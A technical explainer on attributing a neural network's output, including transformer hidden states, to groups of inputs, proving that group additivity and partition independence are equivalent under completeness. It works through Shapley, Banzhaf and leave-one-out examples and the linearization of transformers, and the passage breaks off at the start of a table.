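# Attributing a network's output to groups of inputs: group additivity and independence from the choice of partition

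## Dividing a hidden state among groups of inputs

In machine learning, attribution means dividing a trained model's output among the inputs that produced it. If a language model rates a film review as negative, an attribution gives each word a number, and together the numbers account for the rating. Analysts often want a single share for a group of inputs, such as a word that the model processes in several pieces or a patch of an image. Under many methods, that share depends on how the analyst has grouped the rest of the input, and it may not equal the sum of the shares the group's members would receive individually. Other methods have neither effect. The difference matters when reporting, for example, that a document accounted for 40 percent of an output.

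### Hidden states and components

Most current language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). A transformer maps each token to an embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each layer as a pair of additions. Attention heads first add information from other positions in the text to the vector at the current position. A feed-forward block then computes an update from the resulting vector and adds it to that vector. The vector at a position after a given layer is a hidden state.

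After a few layers, the hidden state at a position is a mixture of many tokens. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a model about to predict the word "time". Suppose the hidden states at two positions add 10 and 4 to the score for "time", and the input word "upon" makes up half of the first state and a quarter of the second. Then "upon" contributes 10 · ½ + 4 · ¼ = 6 to the score. Attributing a hidden state to the inputs means working out such proportions for the vector itself.

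Because a hidden state is a vector, the part of it that goes to a group of inputs is a vector of the same length. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Local Interpretation of Transformer Based on Linear Decomposition*, call this part the component of the group, and they call the splitting of a hidden state into one component per group a decomposition. With two groups g₁ and g₂, a decomposition writes the hidden state h as

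h = h(g₁) + h(g₂).

The equation contains a requirement, completeness: the components of all groups must sum to the quantity under explanation, with nothing left over.

A vector is hard to rank or plot, but an analyst can use the last step of a language model to turn it into a score. The model multiplies the final hidden state by an unembedding matrix, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. The product with a token's column is that token's logit, its raw score before the model converts the scores into probabilities. This multiplication is linear, so the analyst can multiply each component by the column separately, and the results add up to the logit.

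Suppose h = (3, 1) is the sum of two groups' components, (2, −1) and (1, 2). A token whose column is (1, 2) has a logit of 5, to which the groups contribute 0 and 5. A token whose column is (1, −1) has a logit of 2, to which they contribute 3 and −1. One division of the hidden state therefore gives a separate set of scores for each token in the vocabulary, and for the difference between any two logits. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues used such differences to find which words led GPT-2 to give "has" a higher logit than "have" in one sentence, and the explanation pointed to "report", the head noun of the subject.

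Probabilities do not split in this way, because the conversion from logits is not linear. Most transformers normalize the final hidden state before the multiplication, using a scale that they compute from the state itself. In these models, the logits split this way only if the analyst holds the scale at its value for the given input.

### Why analysts group inputs

The most obvious reason to group inputs is that models and people use different units. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, points out that people reason over whole words while transformers process fragments, and that a blood pressure reading such as 68/40 is often split into several pieces. In the translation system that Yang and colleagues examined, the German word "jung" was split into two tokens, "j" and "ung", and few readers want a separate explanation for "j".

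Another reason is that parts of the input can have different origins. A translation system chooses its next word using the source sentence and the words it has already generated. Yang and colleagues treated these as two groups to study translations that departed from the meaning of their source. In one case, "This hotel is bad." was translated into German meaning "The hotel is very centrally located, but still quiet." The words already generated contributed the most to this translation. In a sound translation, their share stayed fairly low, rising only toward the end of a word split into pieces and at the end of the sentence.

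Chatbots and other text generators have the same two-part input. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The words "Le chien est" help to predict "noir", but "black" accounts for its meaning. Over 120 questions that Nguyen put to a language model, the model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the attribution and the question received 25%. An analyst who pools or confuses the two groups will therefore misjudge how much the question mattered.

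Groups can be much larger than a word. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) considers groups made up of all the tokens in a retrieved passage or all the lines of an instruction. For images, the groups are usually single pixels or regions.

The methods discussed here need the groups to form a partition, which is a division of all the inputs into non-overlapping groups. There is no natural choice of partition, as Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2025) show in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* with the phrase "raining cats and dogs". One analyst might use the five tokens "rain", "-ing", "cats", "and" and "dogs" as units, while another might join "rain" and "-ing" to get four words. There is also a case for treating the whole phrase as one unit, since it means heavy rain only when all its words are present. Five tokens allow 52 partitions,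 and Zheng and colleagues conclude that no partition is universally accepted.

The choice of units affects what an analyst learns. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who wanted to know why a model had advised a customer against a restaurant. When the units were sentences, two stood out, one about the restaurant's menu and one about the customer's tastes. The user then split them into phrases such as "specialize in steak tartare" and "signature and only dish". The new scores showed that the model had picked up the decisive fact, that the only dish was raw meat. A measure of how well the explanation matched the model's behavior rose from 0.77 to 0.96. Finer units are not always better, however, and *Tokengeist* (2026) found that scores based on averaged attention were more accurate with sentences, while a different attribution method did better with words.

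### Masked outputs and interactions

Many attribution methods remove some inputs, run the network again and compare the outputs, without examining or changing its hidden states. A network usually needs something in every position, so these methods replace the removed inputs with a neutral value, or baseline. Chen and Guo (2026), in *Shapley in Context*, explain a model's rating of a sentence about a company that reported "strong earnings for this quarter". Their baseline drops "strong", replaces "earnings" with "financial statement" and turns "this quarter" into "this year".

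Other baselines are possible, and each has drawbacks. Delaunay compares deleting a word with replacing it with a placeholder. Deletion leaves more natural text, while a placeholder preserves the positions of the other words but is a symbol that was absent from the models' initial training. Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, also list methods that average over many replacement values and methods that retrain the model without the missing inputs.

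Once the baseline is fixed, every set S of inputs has a masked output v(S), which is the network's output when the inputs in S are present and all others have their neutral values. If N is the set of all inputs, v(N) is the ordinary output and v(∅) is the output on the baseline. Completeness means that the shares sum to v(N) − v(∅), the change that the inputs make together. The output may be a single number, such as a logit, or a hidden state. For a hidden state, the formulas below apply to each coordinate of the vector.

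Masked outputs make it possible to separate what inputs do alone from what they do only in combination. For a single input the effect is I({1}) = v({1}) − v(∅). For two inputs, the analyst takes the joint output and subtracts what each contributes without the other:

I({1,2}) = v({1,2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅).

The last term has a plus sign because the two subtractions remove the baseline output twice. If the output is 1 only when both inputs are present, then I({1,2}) = 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. If either input is enough to produce an output of 1, then I({1,2}) = 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, which corrects for counting the same effect twice. If the network adds up its inputs, the interaction is 0.

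The general rule, inclusion and exclusion, alternates the signs over all subsets L of a set T:

I(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |L|) · v(L), summed over all L ⊆ T,

where |T| is the number of inputs in T. The quantity I(T) is the interaction of T, the part of the masked output that appears only when all the inputs in T are present together. No information gets lost on the way: adding up the interactions of all subsets of S gives back v(S).

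The running example is a very small network, the three-input AND, f = x₁·x₂·x₃. Each input is 1 when present and takes the neutral value 0 when absent, so the output is 1 if all three inputs are present and 0 otherwise. The table shows it alongside an example from Gevaert and Saeys in which the inputs mostly act alone.

| Inputs present | AND: v | AND: I | Comparison: v | Comparison: I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
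| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1, 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 1, 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 2, 3 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 0 |

For the AND, the only nonzero interaction is I({1,2,3}) = 1 − 0 − 0 − 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 − 0 = 1. In the comparison example, each input has its own effect, and inputs 2 and 3 add one extra unit when they occur together.

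### One pair of inputs, two different shares

An attribution has to turn these numbers into one share per input, and some sensible-looking rules for doing this are not complete. Gevaert and Saeys try giving each input the average of v over all the sets that contain it. In the comparison example, this rule gives shares of 4.25, 5 and 6, which sum to 15.25, although the output is 8.

The best-known complete rule is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in the early 1950s for dividing the proceeds of cooperation among the players of a game. With n inputs, the share of input i is

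φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], summed over all sets S that do not contain i.

The first bracket is a weight, the probability that exactly the inputs in S come before input i when all the inputs are added in random order. The second is the change in output when i is added to S. The Shapley value is thus the average change in output when i is added. Chen and Guo applied it to the sentence about earnings. The model's sentiment score was 0.94 for the sentence and −0.04 for the baseline, and the shares were 0.95 for "strong", 0.05 for "earnings" and −0.02 for "for this quarter". The shares sum to 0.98, the difference between the two scores, so they satisfy completeness.

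Shapley's rule is the only one that satisfies completeness and three further conditions: inputs with identical effects get equal shares, an input that never changes the output gets nothing, and an input's share in the sum of two games is the sum of its shares in each game.

There is a simpler way to read the formula. Zheng and colleagues prove, for a somewhat richer kind of interaction, that the Shapley value divides each interaction equally among its members. For the interactions defined above this becomes

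φ(i) = Σ I(T) / |T|, summed over all sets T that contain i.

In the comparison example, input 1 keeps its 1, while inputs 2 and 3 split the extra unit and receive 2.5 and 4.5. The AND has only one interaction, which has size 1 and three members, so each input receives 1/3.

Now suppose that inputs 1 and 2 are two pieces of one word, and the analyst treats the word as a unit. The masking procedure then keeps or removes both pieces together. There are now two units, the word and input 3, and the output is 1 only if both are present. The Shapley value divides the 1 equally between them, so the word's share falls from 2/3 (1/3 for each piece) to 1/2, and input 3's share rises from 1/3 to 1/2. The shares change although the network and its input stay the same, and in both cases the Shapley values sum to the output.

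Either figure for the word could occur in practice. Yang and colleagues got word-level scores from the methods they compared with their own by summing the scores of each word's tokens, which would give 2/3 here. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) averages token scores to score whole sentences, but notes that masking methods can remove a sentence in one piece and score it directly. Scoring the word directly in this way gives 1/2.

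Economists met the same puzzle in bargaining, where players who join forces can end up with less than they would have obtained separately. *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions* (Vidal-Puga, 2005) discusses a case with three players in which players 1 and 2 may bargain as one unit and split that unit's Shapley value. If the two can earn 2 without player 3, merging lowers each one's share from 109/96 to 108/96. If they can earn 2.5, merging raises each share from 39/32 to 40/32.

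## Group additivity and partition independence, and why they are equivalent

Merging inputs 1 and 2 of the three-input AND into one word lowered the word's Shapley value from 2/3 to 1/2 and raised input 3's from 1/3 to 1/2. Yang and colleagues define group additivity, which would have kept the word's value at 2/3, and partition independence, which would have kept input 3's value at 1/3. They prove that a decomposition with either property also has the other.

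### The definitions

The definitions start from a set of inputs X = {x₁, …, xₘ}, which Yang and colleagues call the basis, and a hidden state h that the network computes from them. Given a partition P of the basis, a decomposition of h under P splits h into one component for each group in P. If h(g; P) stands for the component of group g, then

h = Σ h(g; P), summed over all groups g in P.

Yang and colleagues write the component as a fraction, Dh/Dg, though it is not a derivative. They add the partition P as a subscript because the same group might receive different components in different partitions. The components must sum to h for every partition, so completeness is part of the definition. A method whose scores do not sum to h may still be useful, but it is not a decomposition in this sense.

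Group additivity concerns two groups that have no inputs in common:

h(g₁) + h(g₂) = h(g₁ ∪ g₂).

The published formula omits the partitions, but its two sides must refer to different ones, since no partition contains both g₁ and g₁ ∪ g₂. The groups g₁ and g₂ on the left belong to some partition Pₐ, and their union on the right belongs to another partition, P_b. In the simplest case, P_b is Pₐ with g₁ and g₂ merged and the other groups unchanged.

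Partition independence, which Yang and colleagues call consistency, concerns a single group g that occurs in two partitions:

h(g; Pₐ) = h(g; P_b) whenever both Pₐ and P_b contain g.

In their example, the input x₁ is a group of its own both when every input is separate and when all the other inputs form one large group. A consistent decomposition gives x₁ the same component in both cases.

### The proof

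With three inputs, the link between the properties takes only a few lines. Let s₁, s₂ and s₃ be the components when all inputs are separate, and let t₁₂ and t₃ be the components after inputs 1 and 2 merge. Completeness holds in each partition, so

s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = h,

t₁₂ + t₃ = h.

Subtracting the first equation from the second and rearranging gives

t₁₂ − (s₁ + s₂) = s₃ − t₃.

Input 3 gains whatever the merged pair loses, which is 1/6 for the Shapley values of the AND. The left side is zero when the pair's component equals the sum of its parts, and the right side is zero when input 3 keeps its component. Since the two sides are equal, each condition implies the other.

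Yang and colleagues extend this to any number of inputs with a lemma that a decomposition is consistent if and only if it satisfies group additivity.

**From partition independence to group additivity.** Let g₁ and g₂ belong to a partition Pₐ, and let their union belong to a partition P_b. If the two groups together contain all the inputs, completeness makes both sides of the additivity equation equal to h. Otherwise, let R be the set of all remaining inputs, and consider two simpler partitions, {g₁, g₂, R} and {g₁ ∪ g₂, R}. By partition independence, g₁ and g₂ have the same components here as in Pₐ, their union has the same component as in P_b, and R has the same component in both simpler partitions. Completeness then applies twice, once to each simpler partition:

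h(g₁) + h(g₂) = h − h(R),

h(g₁ ∪ g₂) = h − h(R).

The right sides are equal, so the left sides are equal too, which is group additivity.

**From group additivity to partition independence.** For this direction, Yang and colleagues use the finest partition E, in which every input is a group of its own. If g occurs in both Pₐ and P_b, they conclude from group additivity that

h(g; Pₐ) = Σ h({x}; E) = h(g; P_b), summed over all inputs x in g.

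This step has a gap when g contains a single input x. The sum then has one term, and the first equality becomes h({x}; Pₐ) = h({x}; E). This is partition independence for x, which the proof is supposed to establish. Group additivity alone does not imply it, because a single input has no parts to merge.

Completeness closes the gap. Take a partition with three groups a, b and c, and merge b and c. By group additivity, the component of b ∪ c is the sum of the components that b and c had before. Completeness in the new partition, followed by completeness in the old one, gives

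h(a; {a, b ∪ c}) = h − h(b ∪ c; {a, b ∪ c})

= h − h(b; {a, b, c}) − h(c; {a, b, c})

= h(a; {a, b, c}).

So the component of a is the same whether the rest of the input forms one group or two. Since a can be a single input, this proves the lemma for a basis of three inputs.

The definition merges only two groups at a time, so summing over all the inputs in g needs one more argument when g has three or more inputs. After inputs 1 and 2 merge, input 3 belongs to a new partition, where its component might differ from its component in E.

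Let H(g) be the component of g when all the other inputs form one group. The argument for three groups shows that every group in a three-group partition has the component H(g). It also shows that H(a ∪ b) = H(a) + H(b) whenever a and b leave some inputs over. Now take a partition P with four groups, and let e(g) = h(g; P) − H(g) be the amount by which a component departs from H. Merging a and b produces a partition with three groups, so

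h(a; P) + h(b; P) = H(a ∪ b) = H(a) + H(b),

and therefore e(a) + e(b) = 0. The same reasoning gives e(a) + e(c) = 0 and e(b) + e(c) = 0. These three equations hold together only if e(a), e(b) and e(c) are all zero, and the same is true of any other three groups in P. Partitions with five groups follow from those with four in the same way, and so on. Every group thus has the component H(g) in every partition that contains it. (The group of all inputs occurs in only one partition, so there is nothing to prove for it.)

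### What happens without completeness

Some widely used scores are not complete, and these can be group additive without being partition independent, or partition independent without being group additive. The three-input AND shows both cases.

The leave-one-out score of a group g is v(N) − v(N without g), the drop in the output from masking only that group. *llmSHAP* (2025) proves that this score violates completeness, although it gives equal scores to inputs that behave identically and zero to inputs that have no effect. The score is partition independent because its formula does not depend on how the other inputs are grouped. But it is not additive. Masking any one input of the AND takes the output from 1 to 0, so each input scores 1. Masking inputs 1 and 2 together has the same effect, so the pair also scores 1, whereas additivity would require 2.

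The Banzhaf value fails in the opposite way. It is the unweighted average of v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) over all sets S that do not contain input i. Gevaert and Saeys note that it began as a measure of voting power, where it is the probability that a member casts the deciding vote. The AND corresponds to a committee of three that can act only unanimously. Input 1 makes a difference only if inputs 2 and 3 are both present, which is one of four possible sets, so its Banzhaf value is 1/4, and the same is true of inputs 2 and 3.

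If inputs 1 and 2 merge, only two units remain, and each makes a difference in one case out of two. The pair has a value of 1/2, which equals 1/4 + 1/4. But input 3 has also gone from 1/4 to 1/2, so partition independence fails even though the values of merged groups add up. Input 3's value can change because the merger doesn't preserve the total, which rises from 3/4 to 1.

| Partition | Leave-one-out | Banzhaf | Shapley |
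|---|---|---|---|
| {1}, {2}, {3} | 1, 1, 1 (sum 3) | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 (sum 3/4) | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 (sum 1) |
| {1,2}, {3} | 1, 1 (sum 2) | 1/2, 1/2 (sum 1) | 1/2, 1/2 (sum 1) |
| {1,2,3} | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The Banzhaf column also shows why proving additivity for two inputs is not enough to prove it for many. Zheng and colleagues observe that Banzhaf values add up when two inputs merge but not for larger sets. Here the three inputs have values of 1/4 each, which sum to 3/4, while the group of all three has a value of 1. The sums differ, even though each merger is additive, because merging inputs 1 and 2 raises the value of input 3 from 1/4 to 1/2 before it joins them.

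Dividing leave-one-out scores by their sum turns them into percentages and restores completeness, but the scores then depend on the partition. For the AND, each input gets 1/3 when all three are separate, but once inputs 1 and 2 are merged, the pair and input 3 get 1/2 each. The lemma implies this dependence, because the rescaled scores are complete but not additive.

### What a consistent decomposition leaves open

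Consistency removes most of the freedom in a decomposition. Four inputs have 15 partitions: one with a single group, seven with two groups, six with three and one with four. Together these partitions have 1 + 14 + 18 + 4 = 37 group components. Completeness imposes one equation per partition, so without consistency, 37 − 15 = 22 vectors can vary freely. In a consistent decomposition, the component of any group is the sum of its members' vectors, so the four vectors of the single inputs determine all 37 components. These four vectors must sum to h, so only three can vary freely.

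The reduction is much larger for longer inputs. Ten inputs have 115,975 partitions with 562,595 components in total, and in a consistent decomposition ten vectors determine all of these components. The analyst can compute the vectors once for tokens, then add them to get the components for words and sentences.

Conversely, any list of vectors, one per input, that sum to h defines a consistent decomposition if each group receives the sum of its members' vectors. For example, each of the m inputs can receive h/m. A group of k inputs then receives k·h/m, whatever the other groups are, and both properties hold. Alternatively, the first input can receive all of h and the others nothing.

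Neither list depends on what the network does with its inputs. In the comparison example of Gevaert and Saeys, the output was 8, input 1 alone produced an output of 1, and input 3 alone produced an output of 4. Equal shares would still give each of the three inputs 8/3. Shares can therefore be consistent without being faithful, that is, without reflecting how the network arrived at its output. Yang and colleagues use further conditions to choose the vectors, and for a linear function only one choice meets them.

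Further conditions do not always make the shares informative about the network, though. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods that are complete and linear, meaning that if a network adds up functions of single inputs, each input's share depends only on its own function. They asked whether a user can tell from the shares alone how the output responds to a small change in one input, such as whether a higher credit score would raise or lower a loan applicant's predicted risk of default. They proved that, for moderately rich classes of networks, no way of reading the shares can guarantee a better result than random guessing.

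Suppose that a network has one input, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1, and that the output is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual input. Completeness gives the input a share of 1, whether the output is still rising at that point or peaked earlier and is now falling. Group shares add no information, because in a consistent decomposition they are sums of the single shares. For questions such as whether the output is rising or falling, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input and running the network many times.

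Their result concerns the use of attributions to predict the effect of small changes. A division of the output may still be informative for other purposes, such as comparing how much a translation system relies on the source text with how much it relies on its own earlier words. Those uses need some justification other than the algebra of the shares.

### Scores that add up by convention

Many methods score only single inputs, and analysts add these scores to get one for a group. Yang and colleagues did this for the methods they compared with their own, while noting that those methods were inconsistent. That description may seem odd, since the group scores are sums by construction.

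Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) name the two ways of scoring a group with Shapley values that gave 1/2 and 2/3 for the word in the AND. Their own score, groupShapley, treats each group as a single player (1/2), while post-grouped Shapley adds up the values of the features within each group (2/3).

If an analyst defines a group's score as the sum of its members' scores, any set of input scores that sums to the output is complete, additive and partition independent. Post-grouped Shapley values are one example. Additivity and partition independence that follow from this definition reveal nothing about the network or the method. They are informative only when the group can also be scored directly, because the direct score could then differ from the sum. Masking methods can score a group directly by masking all its inputs at once. The linear decomposition of transformers can also do so, by passing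 the whole group's component through the layers as one vector.

Jullum and colleagues prefer the direct score because the sum is not, in their view, a proper Shapley value for the groups and takes longer to compute. With 50 features in five groups, the Shapley formula has 2⁴⁹ terms for each feature but only 2⁴ for each group, a ratio of more than ten trillion. They prove that the two scores agree if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group, and if features in different groups are statistically independent. The independence condition is necessary in their setting because they average the model's predictions over the values that the missing features are likely to have, given the known ones, instead of using a fixed neutral value.

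They also suggest that explaining the same prediction with several groupings may be useful. This is reasonable, but with groupShapley a group that appears in two of these explanations can have a different score in each. Readers comparing the explanations need to know that the difference may come entirely from how the other inputs are grouped.

A group can have more than one direct score. Zheng and colleagues propose a score for a group S that uses only the interactions containing every member of S:

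φ(S) = Σ (|S| / |T|) · I(T), summed over all sets T that contain S.

(Their version also counts a second type of interaction, in which any one member is enough to produce the effect.) For the word in the AND, the formula gives 2/3, the same as the sum of the Shapley values. In the comparison example, no interaction contains both input 1 and input 2, so the pair's score is 0, whereas their Shapley values sum to 3.5. The score does not depend on how the other inputs are grouped, so it is partition independent. It is not additive, and it is not complete either, because the pair and input 3 together receive 4.5 of the output of 8. Zheng and colleagues account for the remaining 3.5 with a separate term for the interactions that contain only part of the group. They consider such conflicts between group scores and single-input scores unavoidable, and think an explanation should show them rather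 than force them to zero.

Even when scores are summed, the attributions still depend on the choice of the smallest units. In the AND example, input 3 has a share of 1/3 in every later grouping if the analyst starts from tokens, but 1/2 if the analyst starts from words, with inputs 1 and 2 already joined. Each set of sums is consistent, but the two sets disagree.

Even a score built on sums can lose group additivity at a later step. In *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, Pollard and Wray (2025) examined models that answer multiple-choice questions about videos. They computed Shapley values for video frames and words, took absolute values, and derived two measures for the video, the question and the answer options. One measure is each part's fraction of the total. For the model FrozenBiLM on one dataset, the fractions were 0.09 for the video, 0.33 for the question and 0.58 for the answers.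 Combining the question and answers into a single text group gives 0.91 for the text and leaves the video at 0.09.

The other measure is meant to prevent a long video from dominating because it has many frames. It takes the average absolute value per feature in each part and divides it by the sum of the three averages. If all three averages are equal, each part scores 1/3. If the analyst then joins the question and the answers into one part, the text has the same average as before, and the video's score rises to 1/2 even though the Shapley values of the frames have not changed. Scores of this type are therefore comparable only between studies that divide the input into the same parts.

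### Properties with similar names

The words "additive" and "consistent" have several other meanings in work on attribution, and Shapley values are additive and consistent in most of those senses. The table compares Shapley values with the rule that gives every input an equal share.

| Property | What it compares | Shapley values | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group additivity | a merged group and its parts | no | yes |
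| Partition independence | one group in two partitions | no | yes |
| Completeness | all shares in one partition and the output | yes | yes |
| Additivity over models | two networks and their sum | yes | yes |
| Consistency in the SHAP paper | one input in two networks | yes | no |
| Reduced-game consistency | a game before and after some players leave | yes | yes |

Completeness is the property most easily mistaken for group additivity, because both involve sums. It requires the shares within a single partition to sum to the output, whereas group additivity requires the attributions under two partitions to agree. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) describe completeness as a check that the accounting is comprehensive, and consider it desirable when people use the output as a number, as with a model that estimates insurance premiums.

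*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) calls the same idea "local accuracy". The paper introduced SHAP ("Shapley additive explanations"), a popular family of methods based on Shapley values. "Additive" here means that the explanation is a constant plus one term for each input that is present. For the AND, the constant is 0 and each term is 1/3, so with only inputs 1 and 2 present, the explanation gives 2/3 while the network's output is 0. The two are guaranteed to agree only when all inputs are present or none are, so this kind of additivity does not imply that 2/3 is the right score for the pair.

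**Additivity over models** is the Shapley condition on sums of games, applied to networks. Zheng and colleagues call it "additivity", while Sundararajan and colleagues call a slightly more general version "linearity". Adding a network that outputs x₃ to the AND gives input 3 a Shapley value of 1/3 + 1 = 4/3. Merging inputs 1 and 2 changes this value to 1/2 + 1 = 3/2. Additivity over models holds under both partitions, but input 3's share still depends on the partition.

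**Consistency in the SHAP paper** is a rule about two networks with the same inputs. If adding input i changes the output of network f′ by at least as much as it changes the output of network f, whichever other inputs are present, then the share of i in f′ must be at least as large as its share in f. For instance, doubling the output of the AND doubles the Shapley value of each input from 1/3 to 2/3. Lundberg and Lee prove that, among explanations of their additive form, only Shapley values satisfy consistency, local accuracy and a condition on missing inputs.

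Equal shares violate the rule, as a comparison of the AND with the network x₁·x₂·x₃ − x₂ shows. Input 1 has the same effect in both networks for every combination of the other inputs, so its share should not fall. But the new network outputs 0 when all inputs are present, so the equal share of input 1 drops from 1/3 to 0. Shapley values are thus consistent in the sense of Lundberg and Lee but not in the sense of Yang and colleagues, while equal shares are consistent only in the second sense. A claim that a method is "consistent" is therefore hard to interpret without a definition.

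**Reduced-game consistency** comes from game theory, where Mas-Colell and Hart (1989), in *Potential, Value, and Consistency*, used it to characterize the Shapley value. The idea is that some players take their payments and leave, and the others divide what remains by the same rule. If the rule is consistent, the remaining players receive what they would have received in the original game. Hart (1994), in *The Harsanyi Value*, defines the new game as follows. If T is the set of players who stay and L is the set of those who leave, the worth of a group S within T is

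v(S ∪ L) − Σ φᵢ(S ∪ L), summed over all players i in L,

where φᵢ(S ∪ L) is the payment that i would receive in a game among the players in S ∪ L only.

Suppose we set aside input 3 of the AND along with its Shapley value, 1/3. Inputs 1 and 2 together are then worth 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. Each alone is worth 0, since a game with only that input and input 3 produces nothing. The Shapley value divides the 2/3 equally, so each input still receives 1/3. By Hart's theorem, the Shapley value is the only rule that is consistent in this sense and splits the gains of cooperation equally between two players.

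In this game inputs 1 and 2 remain separate, and the departing input's share is removed with it. Merging removes no inputs, but inputs 1 and 2 can then only act together. The terms are easy to confuse here too, since Gevaert and Saeys use "reduced game" for the game that results from merging players. They also use "2-efficiency" for group additivity for a pair of players, which requires that two merged players receive the sum of their separate values.

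## Transformers treated as linear at a single input

Only one of the many consistent decompositions of a linear function meets two further conditions that Yang and colleagues set. A nonlinear model such as a transformer acts as a linear function on a particular input if the analyst fixes some of its internal quantities at the values they take on that input.

### The only decomposition of a linear function

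Suppose that a hidden state is a linear function of the input vectors,

h = W₁x₁ + W₂x₂ + … + Wₘxₘ,

where each W is a fixed matrix. As before, h(g) is the component of h that belongs to group g. One condition, which Yang and colleagues call orthogonality, assigns each input vector entirely to its own group:

xᵢ(g) = xᵢ if g contains input i, and 0 otherwise.

The other condition, linearity, requires components to follow additions and matrix multiplications:

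(h₁ + h₂)(g) = h₁(g) + h₂(g),

(Wh)(g) = W · h(g).

These conditions determine every component. By linearity,

h(g) = Σ (Wᵢxᵢ)(g) = Σ Wᵢ · xᵢ(g), summed over all inputs i.

Orthogonality removes the terms whose inputs lie outside g, which leaves

h(g) = Σ Wᵢxᵢ, summed over the inputs i in g.

Each group therefore receives the sum of its own terms. For the function 2x₁ + 3x₂ + 4x₃ with all inputs equal to 1, the single inputs get 2, 3 and 4, and inputs 1 and 2 together get 5. The decomposition is group additive and partition independent because it only adds up the terms of single inputs. Equal shares also have both properties, but they violate orthogonality because, for h = x₁, they would give part of x₁ to groups that do not contain it.

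Yang and colleagues point out that most attribution methods agree with this decomposition when the function is linear. Their examples include leave-one-out scores and integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient along a path from the baseline to the input. When the function is nonlinear, the methods diverge and may lose consistency.

The proof takes the matrices as given. A function that is linear everywhere determines its matrices, but at a single input several different matrices can fit. When all three inputs are 1, the three-input AND outputs x₁·x₂·x₃ = 1. An analyst could treat x₁·x₂ as a fixed coefficient of 1 that multiplies x₃, which would give input 3 the whole output. Treating x₂·x₃ as the coefficient would give the whole output to input 1. Both decompositions are consistent, so for a nonlinear network the uniqueness result applies only after the analyst has decided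 which quantities to treat as coefficients.

### Linearizing a transformer step by step

Yang and colleagues treat attention weights and normalization scales as coefficients. Both depend on the input, so the analyst runs the network normally, records their values and then holds them fixed. In this frozen network, every hidden state has the form

h = Σ Wᵢxᵢ + Σ Cₗbₗ,

where the x are the input embeddings, the b are biases (constant vectors that the linear layers add), and the W and C are matrices. The proof is by induction. An embedding already has this form, since xᵢ is the identity matrix times xᵢ. It remains to check that each operation in a transformer preserves the form:

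- A linear layer computes h′ = Ah + b. It multiplies every existing term by A and adds its own bias as a new source.
- An attention head computes a₁Ah₁ + … + aₘAhₘ, a weighted sum of transformed hidden states from different positions. With the weights a₁, …, aₘ fixed, this is a sum of matrices times vectors. A layer with several heads adds up several such sums.
- A residual connection adds two hidden states, so it adds the two matrices that belong to each source.
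- Layer normalization subtracts the average coordinate from every coordinate and multiplies the result by the scale s = 1/√Var(h). The subtraction is linear, since h − Mh gives the same result if every entry of the matrix M is 1/n for a vector of length n. Only s depends on h in a nonlinear way, and s is now fixed.
- ReLU, the activation function in the feed-forward block, replaces negative coordinates with 0. For a given vector, multiplying by a diagonal matrix has the same effect, with a 1 for each coordinate that ReLU keeps and a 0 for each one it removes.

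Holding the ReLU matrix fixed is a milder step than holding the attention weights and scales fixed, because the matrix stays exactly right for nearby inputs as long as no coordinate changes sign. The attention weights and scales generally change whenever the input does.

After these steps, the uniqueness result applies, with the biases treated as one more group alongside the groups of inputs. The inputs' components sum to the hidden state minus the bias component. How to divide that sum among the inputs is a separate problem.

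Many transformers use smoother activation functions than ReLU, such as GELU in the text model RoBERTa. Yang and colleagues replaced GELU with ReLU and retrained the model on each task. On RTE, a small test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy dropped from 78.7 to 56.3. It recovered to 77.3 when they gave the model some additional general language training before retraining it on the task.

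*DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) keeps the original activation function f by multiplying each coordinate of every component by f(x)/x, where x is that coordinate's total across the components. GELU turns 1 into about 0.84, so if a coordinate's total is 1, each of its parts is multiplied by about 0.84, and the parts still sum to the output. For ReLU, the ratio is 1 or 0, as in the diagonal matrix.

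### A two-token example

For example, a layer might have two tokens, x₁ = (0, 4) and x₂ = (4, 0). At the position of token 2, the attention head swaps the coordinates of each vector and gives token 1 a weight of 3/4 and token 2 a weight of 1/4. Through the head, token 1 contributes 3/4 · (4, 0) = (3, 0) and token 2 contributes 1/4 · (0, 4) = (0, 1). The residual connection adds x₂ itself, so the hidden state at that position is (7, 1).

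The example uses the simpler normalization found in Llama models, which divides by the root mean square of the coordinates without subtracting their average. The root mean square of (7, 1) is √((49 + 1)/2) = 5, so the scale is 1/5. The feed-forward block takes the normalized vector (n₁, n₂), computes n₁ + 2n₂ + 0.2 and −n₁ + 5n₂, where 0.2 is a bias, and applies ReLU. (The example omits the block's other linear layer.) A residual connection then adds the result to (7, 1).

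| After this step | Token 1 | Token 2 | Bias | Tokens merged | Hidden state |
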